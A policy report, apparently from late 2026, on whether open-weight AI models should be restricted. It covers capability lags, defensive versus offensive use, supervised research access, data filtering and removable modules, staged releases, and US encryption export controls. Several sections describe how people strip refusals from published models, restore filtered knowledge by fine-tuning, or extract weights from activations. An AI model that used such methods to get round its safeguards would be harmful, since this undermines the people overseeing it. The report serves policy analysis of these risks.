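| Epoch AI | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
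| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | 3 December | 3 months |

All these figures compare models that outsiders could test. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their own lead could be longer.

### Why the lag differs by task

Models that perform almost equally well on short tasks can differ widely on long ones, because small differences in reliability compound. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes with probability p³². At 98% per step, it succeeds in about 52% of attempts, compared with about 14% at 94% per step. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly concludes that Kimi K3 trails closed models less in basic knowledge than in sustaining a long operation through setbacks.

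How far open-weight models appear to lag also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark suits models from a particular era, so a single set can't fairly compare models from different years. Once the best models score close to the maximum on an old test, an open-weight model can catch up on that test while remaining well behind on harder problems.

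Training may also explain part of the difference. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks support the accusation that its developer distilled American models. A distilled model would probably learn least about subjects where the original model's safeguards block answers. This evidence is indirect, since the developer might instead have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming.

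Open-weight models hardly lag behind closed ones on some defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tests how well models write rules for detecting attacks. The best open-weight and best closed models differ by at most 0.04 on each measure, where a perfect score is 1. By contrast, in the Chrome tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the strongest closed models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

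### Whether openness favours defenders

The open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But it argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied within days in a statement on the company's website. He agrees that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wants both open and closed models tested before release to settle such questions.

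The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the view of Hugging Face's Clément Delangue that a system that stops one cyberattack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Both men have a point about software. Once someone has written a repair, copying it takes almost no effort, so one defender's discovery can protect millions of users. But installing the repair can take months, especially on hospital equipment that must keep running. The test of detection rules supports the letter by showing that defenders can do some important work with open-weight models. So does the Hugging Face investigation, in which a hosted model's refusals delayed the defence. But neither shows that defenders gain more than attackers when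 a new model comes out.

Developers can instead host a model and give access only to vetted users. Defenders who get early access to a stronger model gain a lead over attackers, which they would not have if the weights were published to everyone at once. But small organisations may have trouble getting access.

In biology, Amodei's concern is plausible but unproven. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices doing laboratory work, while Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit for novices on computer-based tasks. Neither study measured how much the same models help vaccine research or disease surveillance, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. However, mistakes differ in how much harm they do, since a company can restore files from a backup but deaths in an epidemic are permanent.

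For sexual imagery, open release has few defensive benefits to weigh against misuse. Victims gain almost no protection from having the same image generator as the offender, though researchers may use open models to improve detection.

### What a few months' warning is worth

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. Its value depends on how fast they act. Suppose that they use a new closed model to find a set of flaws and publish repairs at once, and that a share p of the computers still at risk install them each month. After m months, the share still at risk is

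(1 − p)ᵐ.

If half of the remaining vulnerable systems update each month, only 6% are still at risk after four months and less than 1% after seven. If a tenth update each month, 66% are still at risk after four months and 48% after seven. The same warning therefore helps a lot with a browser that updates itself, but fairly little with neglected hospital equipment.

A published repair can also shorten the time defenders have before an attack, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help. The experiment took place offline, and the researchers could not repeat it with Chrome, but it suggests that software makers now need to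 deliver repairs to users very soon after publishing them.

Low prices let attackers attempt more targets. UK AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker targeting thousands of poorly protected systems may prefer the cheaper model even if its capabilities are several months behind.

The warning period can also be longer than the average lag. Mythos Preview, which showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index in April. Six months later, GLM-5.3 had not matched that score.

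The few months before open-weight models match the newest closed models could be enough time to test whether the closed models help people make weapons, but not to prepare a vaccine against an unknown virus. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating the public took much longer.

The tests would have to be faster than the novice trial, which ended on 22 August 2025 and whose results came out on 18 February 2026. By then, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than o3, the strongest model available when the trial began.

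## Supervised access and safer releases as alternatives to a ban

Governments and developers have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Supervised access lets vetted outsiders study a model in depth while its weights stay with the developer. Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it, or widen access in stages and stop if they find a serious risk in testing.

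### Experiments without the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs experiments on large open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works:

1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model, which lists its layers but contains no weights. The model's developer controls who may download the outline.
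2. On an ordinary laptop, the researcher writes code that states which activations to record or change and which results to keep.
3. A free program called NNsight turns this code into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF.
4. NDIF's server already has the model in memory. It runs the researcher's text through the model and carries out the operations at the right points in the calculation.
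5. The server sends back only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

Someone could use this to repeat the study by Arditi and colleagues that found a "refusal direction" in chat models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 numbers per token. Recording all of them for 100,000 tokens would produce 131 GB. If the server does the averaging and subtraction, it only has to return the direction for the chosen layer, which takes up 16 KB.

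Researchers can also change activations, trace how strongly each part of the model affects an answer, and run small training loops. These changes apply only to their own experiment, so many people can share one copy of the model. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster than a laboratory's own machine for those with 3 billion or more, because the researcher did not have to load the model first.

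Sharing a running copy of a model matters because even free weights can be expensive to use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the inner workings of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only weak models that scored below 40% on a common test of general knowledge. In 16-bit form, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of 70 chips with 80 GB each. At $2 per chip-hour, running it continuously would cost about $1.2 million a year, or $25,000 for each of fifty research groups sharing it.

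### Extending the method to hosted models

NDIF does not offer closed models such as GPT or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same system without handing over their weights. Anthropic has long had an internal tool, Garçon, for remote experiments. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that currently shows outsiders a closed model's internal states.

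A company would have to restrict what leaves the server, because activations can reveal weights. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to produce outputs y = Wx. If someone records enough inputs and outputs and arranges them as the columns of two tables, X and Y, they can calculate

W = YX⁻¹.

For a step with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 suitable examples are enough to calculate the weights. The company could prevent this by returning only averages and other summaries, or by limiting how much data each user receives, but either measure would rule out some experiments.

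So far, companies have given outsiders access to their models mostly to test for dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Testers with black-box access see only the model's outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible tokens. Testers with white-box access can read all the activations and fine-tune the model. Most outside testers get black-box access for a few days. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

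Deeper access is risky for the company because a tester might leak trade secrets, take ideas to a competitor, or use a version of the model without refusals for a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of everything a tester does. These measures take staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

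Researchers could do the most sensitive work in a secure facility. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital environments for analysing confidential information. The US Census Bureau similarly lets approved researchers study its unpublished records on locked-down systems, and officials check the results before releasing them. A facility for AI models could give researchers full use of the weights on machines with no internet connection.

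The table compares these arrangements with a download.

| | Download | Remote service like NDIF | Vetted access to a hosted model | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Everything in the weights | Activations and temporary changes | Usually outputs only | Potentially everything, including training data |
| Cost to the researcher | Owning or renting chips | Low, because users share chips | Low, but the developer needs staff | Vetting and perhaps travel |
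| Speed | Immediate start, but large models need preparation | Fast once approved | Depends on negotiations | Slow, because staff check people and results |
| Independence | Full | The host can refuse or stop | The developer sets the terms | Depends on who runs it |
| Confidentiality | Data stays with the researcher | Data goes to the host | Data goes to the developer | The host may inspect everything |
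| Replicability | As long as anyone keeps a copy | As long as the host keeps the model | Until the developer withdraws it | As long as the facility keeps the model and admits others |

A good remote service could replace most of what a download offers for research on how models work, and it would be better than a download for groups without large computers. It would be much less useful to a hospital that can't send out its records, and almost useless to hobbyists who want to adapt a model and share the result.

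Researchers' independence is harder to secure than deep technical access. A company could turn away a known critic, or learn about an embarrassing finding before the researcher publishes it. A public body could avoid these problems by holding the weights and choosing the researchers itself, but its copy would need defences as strong as the developer's. Secure enclaves, chips that keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner, could hide the weights from the researcher and the experiment from the company. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools must become more efficient before they can handle large models reliably.

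### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves its knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can make that knowledge accessible again. If developers leave the dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to add the knowledge through further training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model got all the data. For the others, a program first flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms connected with biological threats. It flagged 8.42% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final stage.

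In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage and let about half of them back in. The complete two-step filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers then tested the models on a public set of biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

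The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. But the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, but expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. Their dataset and its accompanying questions are part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. An individual might not be able to afford that, but a state easily could.

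The study has other limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such text, helped with this. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents.
- The models were much weaker than the best open ones, and the researchers tested only factual knowledge of biology.
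- Filtering seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on a few specific facts.
- Other attacks might work better than the ones the researchers tried.

Later work has made relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one trained with filtering alone. Even if the computing cost of an attack rose by the same factor, a determined actor could probably afford it, but collecting 20 times as much specialised text could be harder.

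Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

Filtering is less suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open problem, along with the possibility that larger models could infer dangerous facts from harmless text. A model with no knowledge of attacks might also have been useless in the Hugging Face investigation.

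*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that anyone who can filter training data can also suppress whatever they dislike. A government could use filtering to keep information about a massacre or an opposition party out of a model, and users would struggle to restore it. Publishing the filter's rules would help outsiders detect such censorship, though a detailed list of dangerous terms might also help an attacker.

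### Training removable modules

Filtering withholds the knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. To offer several versions, a developer would have to train each one separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, developed at the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic.

Their model has a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. When the training program reads a text on virology, it runs the core and the virology module together. It always adjusts the module's weights but only sometimes adjusts the core's, so knowledge of virology collects mainly in the module. On ordinary text, it occasionally switches on a random module so the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and publish the rest.

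To measure how much knowledge remains, the researchers compare the model with a normal one trained on everything. They find the point in the normal model's training at which it predicted virology text equally well, and calculate

R = C(same) / C(full),

where C(same) is the computation the normal model had used by then and C(full) is the computation for its whole training run. Ideally, R would be 0 for a subject the developer has removed and at least 1 for everything else.

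In a small experiment with children's stories, the model still scored 0.95 on topics whose modules stayed in place. On one removed topic it scored 0.61, slightly lower than the 0.65 of a model that had never seen those stories. Much of the 0.61 probably reflects general grammar, which helps a model predict any text. The researchers then trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Larger models retained less of the removed subjects.

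One training run with four modules can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model. When half the texts had no label, the method also removed subjects more effectively than filtering, which left the unlabelled texts in the training data. The score on removed subjects was 0.60 with the method and 0.85 with filtering.

A developer could publish the version without sensitive modules and give vetted biologists supervised access to the full one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar split for hosted models, with a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users.

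Evidence that the removed knowledge stays out is still limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore it with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a larger effort to recover part of it. They have not tested frontier-sized models or checked what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions. They also acknowledge that there may be no way to cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily. Thieves could still target the full version of the model.

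### OpenAI's worst-case test

People can remove a published model's refusals, so testing it as released reveals little about what an attacker could do with it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made versions that no longer refused and were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

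They compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats.

- **Biology.** The researchers' own tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding errors in experiments and planning an attack. The strengthened gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests another one came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.
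- **Hacking.** No version of gpt-oss outperformed o3 in security competitions. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models. The researchers did not strengthen the other open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals. But they had little specialised training data and used simple tools, so a skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

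The test also gave reason to doubt that partial filtering is enough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without such a cut.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard and made the decision without outside oversight. Hundreds of versions with refusals removed appeared after the release, as the testers had assumed they would.

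Small steps can also add up. If each release may be up to 5% more capable than the best open-weight model before it, then after n releases the total increase can reach

1.05ⁿ − 1,

which is 63% after ten releases and almost 100% after fourteen. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk. A regulator could do so by setting a fixed ceiling as well as a limit on each step.

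### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, tested its Inkling models in a similar way before publishing their weights in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, trials by four outside organisations and an experiment with versions that no longer refused requests. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

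For stronger models, it proposes to widen access gradually:

1. Selected defenders use the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools.
3. Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
4. The public uses it under monitoring, which shows how people try to misuse it.
5. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports doing so.

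The company says these stages need not follow a fixed order, and some models may never reach the last one. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop. It sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it can earn money from a model that stays at an intermediate stage.

OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019. It initially withheld the full version over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It published increasingly large versions over nine months, ending with the full one. GPT-2 was far too weak to test whether a staged release can contain a dangerous model, but the release showed that a developer can hold back weights and publish them later.

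Like a national ban, staging delays public access only until a developer elsewhere publishes a comparable model.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, propose tiers of access based on a model's demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. They base the proposal on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which only approved researchers can use, under security rules.

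The restricted download is the weakest part of this scheme because the weights could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Anyone could then use the model, whereas a leaked medical database harms the patients in it. A remote service would suit the most dangerous models better.

### What happens when a model fails

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests to determine whether a particular model is too risky, instead of a general ban on open weights. But if the law forbids the release of models that fail, this approach still amounts to a ban on those models.

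*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so an open-weight model could fail where an equally capable hosted one passes. Z.ai's acceptance of this principle is notable because it is a leading publisher of open weights, though the framework is voluntary.

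Tests also misclassify some models. Suppose a regulator examines 100 models, of which 10 are too dangerous to publish. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the others, it blocks 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and lets 2 dangerous ones through. Because the regulator can reverse a refusal later but nobody can recall a published model, there is good reason to accept some wrongful refusals. Developers would need a way to appeal and get another test, since a wrongful refusal could otherwise become permanent.

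A developer whose model fails could remove the dangerous knowledge and try again, offer the model only as a hosted service, or wait. Waiting can make sense because some risks shrink as the rest of the world adapts. A model that finds flaws in common software becomes less dangerous once companies fix those flaws, but help with making a biological virus may stay dangerous for many years.

A national testing requirement, like a national ban, would not stop releases from other countries. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons, which threaten it too.

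The loss to science would be smaller if the law required the developer of a blocked model to offer supervised access to it. Outside researchers could then study the model and check whether the regulator was right to block it.

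## What export controls on cryptography did

The United States has tried before to slow the spread of software that anyone could copy. Its export laws treated strong encryption as a weapon until late 1996 and kept strict limits on it until January 2000. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The policy slowed the use of encryption for a time and did some harm to American companies and their customers. Opponents of limits on open-weight models often cite it as a failure.

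### The licensing system

The most thorough study from the period is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a National Research Council committee of experts in law, intelligence and computing. According to the study, advanced cryptography largely belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until the 1970s. Companies then began to sell encryption to banks and other businesses.

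Encryption products were on the US Munitions List, along with weapons. A company that wanted to export one needed the State Department's approval, and the NSA advised on the danger to national security. The department had no deadline and could keep its reasons secret, and no court could review a refusal. The Commerce Department ran a milder system for dual-use goods. It had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

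The committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. Anyone who wanted a licence had to explain the product to the government first. Senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did.

### Keys of 40 bits

A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and an attacker can try them one by one. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed that ordinary commercial programs could move to the milder system if their keys had no more than 40 bits. The limit was 512 bits for the separate step in which two computers agree on a key. The committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

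In the summer of 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same with one $83,000 machine, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key would have taken it

2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed about 2,750 years for a 56-bit key. The version of the Netscape web browser sold in American shops could use 128-bit keys.

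### PGP and the printed source code

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. The Senate was then considering a resolution stating that communications systems should let the government read their users' messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later lawsuit, he explains that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal.

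Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP. Someone else posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. His preface to a book of the program's source code, *Author's preface to the book* (1995), suggests that the investigation made PGP more popular.

Federal prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 and declined to say why, according to the announcement McCullagh (1996) posted in *US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release*. The next day McCullagh passed on a warning from prosecutor William Keane, who had told the Wall Street Journal that people should not conclude "the Internet is now free for export".

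Books were easier to export than software. The State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which contained working source code, but not a disk with the same code. One critic objected that terrorists could type the code in themselves. The National Research Council found some logic in the decision, because typing the code took effort and could introduce errors, and the government relied on many small obstacles instead of one complete barrier. But the council's committee also wrote that the system looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme.

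MIT Press asked the State Department in January 1995 whether it could export Zimmermann's book, which used a typeface that computers could scan. The press had received no answer when it published the book that March. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version of PGP and released a working program.

### Commerce Department control and the relaxation of 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could export software with 56-bit keys if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Key recovery means keeping a spare key that the authorities could obtain to read a user's data.

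The 56-bit limit soon looked weak as well. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

Encryption bills passed committees in both houses of Congress in 1999 but went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The government announced that September that it would relax the rules, and published the changes on 14 January 2000. Companies could then sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a review of the product, and programmers could post public source code online if they notified the government.

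Some controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists review before sale, reports after export, and licensing for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

### How far the controls slowed encryption

Supporters of the controls told the National Research Council that few foreign businesses used encryption and that much of the traffic intercepted worldwide was still readable. The council's committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies sold general-purpose programs, such as word processors and browsers, with built-in encryption. The Commerce Department and the NSA had found no such programs from foreign companies.

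Most people use whatever protection comes with their software, so weak encryption in popular products mattered more to the NSA than strong encryption in specialist ones. The committee applied the same reasoning to PGP, judging that two copies abroad posed no plausible threat to national security but that 20 million might.

The committee could not tell how much of the delay the controls had caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so indifference to security was probably part of the reason. But the controls had also weakened products sold in the United States, which makes Americans a poor comparison group. The FBI itself told the committee that the controls had quite possibly slowed and reduced the spread of encryption in the American market.

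The controls did not work against the most capable targets. The major powers developed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that the United States could not break in practice.

### What the controls cost

The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The lowest plausible figure was a few hundred million dollars a year, roughly the sales of products made only for security. The highest was tens of billions, which covered all hardware and software that might include encryption. These figures don't show how many sales companies lost, because a foreign customer who expected delays might never have contacted an American supplier.

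Officials said they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that the real negotiations took place before they applied, and that they did not apply for products the government had already said it would reject. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called approval a formality.

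Small companies had no legal departments to deal with the export rules and were the most likely to leave encryption out entirely. One company even removed the features that check a user's identity, although the rules allowed those features.

Export controls often left Americans with weaker products. Netscape offered a browser with weak encryption for download, because foreigners could download it too, and sold a stronger version in shops. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient.

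Weak security also exposed American companies abroad. After intruders copied files from a multinational company's office in China, the company told the committee that encryption would have reduced the damage. The export rules had made it harder to install encryption there because the office was Chinese-owned.

The main burden on academics was uncertainty. Lecturers did not know whether they needed a licence to teach cryptography to a class that included foreign students. The government rarely enforced this part of the rules, but people could break the law without knowing it. Several academics sued, including Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger.

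### The growth of foreign products

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. British companies made 139 of the products and German companies 104. At least 167 used strong methods, most of them with keys of 112 bits or more. The survey also listed 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

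Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and some of the researchers worked for a security software company. But the survey listed each product by name, so critics could check it. A more serious limitation is that the survey counted products rather than users, and a country can have many encryption products that hardly anyone installs.

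Foreign companies could benefit from the controls, as the German company Brokat did. It sold banks stronger encryption than they could get with Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped it win a much larger business than encryption alone. Hoffman and colleagues quote these figures from an advisory committee to the Commerce Department.

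American companies also moved work abroad. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in *Attack of the week* (2015) that RSA Security hired foreign developers to write its encryption software, because importing strong encryption into the United States was easier than exporting it.

### FREAK and Logjam

Web servers had to communicate with both American and foreign browsers, so their designers included a strong encryption mode and the weaker "export-grade" mode that the export rules required. Many servers still supported the weaker mode in 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules.

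Researchers announced an attack called FREAK on 3 March 2015. Green describes the steps:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary, strong encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the connection changes this to a request for export-grade encryption.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
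5. The attacker breaks the key by finding the two prime numbers whose product it contains, and can then read and change everything the two sides send.

Breaking one key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing. Many servers each kept using one weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could break it once and then attack many visitors. At first, 36.7% of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's. This share later fell to 6.5%, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015).

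Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe Logjam, an attack on a different way of agreeing on a key. The browser and the server share a large prime number p and another number g. They choose secret numbers a and b and send each other

gᵃ mod p and gᵇ mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Each side can then calculate the same key, gᵃᵇ mod p, but an eavesdropper must first work out a or b. Most of this work depends only on p, and nearly all the vulnerable servers used one of two 512-bit primes. The researchers spent a week preparing for each prime. After that, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. The attack worked on 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular web domains.

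The export rules were only one cause of these flaws. FREAK also depended on the programming error in browsers, and Logjam exploited a design mistake in the connection. No law in 2015 required companies to keep the export-grade mode, but the attacks would not have worked in this form if the government had never made companies build it.

### Comparing encryption with model weights

#### Copying and downloads

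Encryption software and model weights are equally easy to copy exactly. The National Research Council noted that a single program taken abroad could be copied an unlimited number of times. Model weights are much larger files, but connections have become faster. In the mid-1990s, an encryption program that filled a 1.4 MB floppy disk took six or seven minutes to send over a good modem. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a million times larger and takes about three hours over a one-gigabit connection.

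An export rule also affects people at home, because a public download is hard to limit to one country. In 1994 the State Department suggested two ways to post encryption software online legally. The site could accept only connections from the United States and Canada, or it could change the file's name every few minutes and display the current name beside a notice that the file was for Americans and Canadians only. Neither would have stopped a determined foreigner. If the United States applied export controls to published weights, developers would similarly have to rely on weak checks, withhold the model from everyone, or publish a less capable version worldwide. The January 2025 rule on weights avoided this problem by exempting published models.

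#### Foreign suppliers

Export controls on encryption had some effect because American companies dominated the market for ordinary software. American developers do not dominate open-weight models, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. The controls' partial success is therefore weak evidence that the United States could achieve a similar delay by restricting weights alone.

An agreement among countries would help, but it would have to include the main suppliers. In December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on common rules for encryption. Israel was not a member, although the Israeli company Check Point led the world market for firewalls, which protect networks from intruders. China is not a member today.

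#### The cost of a replacement

One skilled person could write an encryption program from published mathematics. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP without funding. In Australia, Eric Young led the development of a free encryption library that programmers around the world used. The National Research Council pointed out that a person could memorize encryption methods and carry them across a border.

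A frontier model can't spread in this way. Its developer can explain the method in a paper, but to reproduce the model a reader still needs the data, the engineers and, for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about $139 million of rented computing. The weights can't be printed in a book as PGP's code was, because at 3,000 characters a page those of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill more than 900 million pages. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) also observes that people write source code partly for others to read, while even an expert can't understand a list of weights by looking at it.

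Frontier training is also concentrated in a few companies. Controlling encryption meant dealing with hundreds of suppliers and any programmer with a computer, whereas a few governments could together cover most of the developers able to train a frontier model. The argument that encryption controls failed because anyone could rewrite the software therefore doesn't apply to an unpublished frontier model. Once the model's weights are published, the cost of training no longer limits who can use it.

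#### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can also hide criminals' messages, which was the government's concern, but it does not help anyone break into a computer or design a virus. The 40-bit limit therefore directly reduced ordinary users' security. A language model can help both attackers and defenders, so restricting it may prevent some attacks and hinder some defences.

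FREAK and Logjam are poor arguments against leaving certain dangerous knowledge out of a published model. A weak key lets a stranger read a customer's bank details, but a model that knows little virology does not expose its user to anyone. The attacks are a better argument against requiring secret access for the authorities, since criminals might find that access too.

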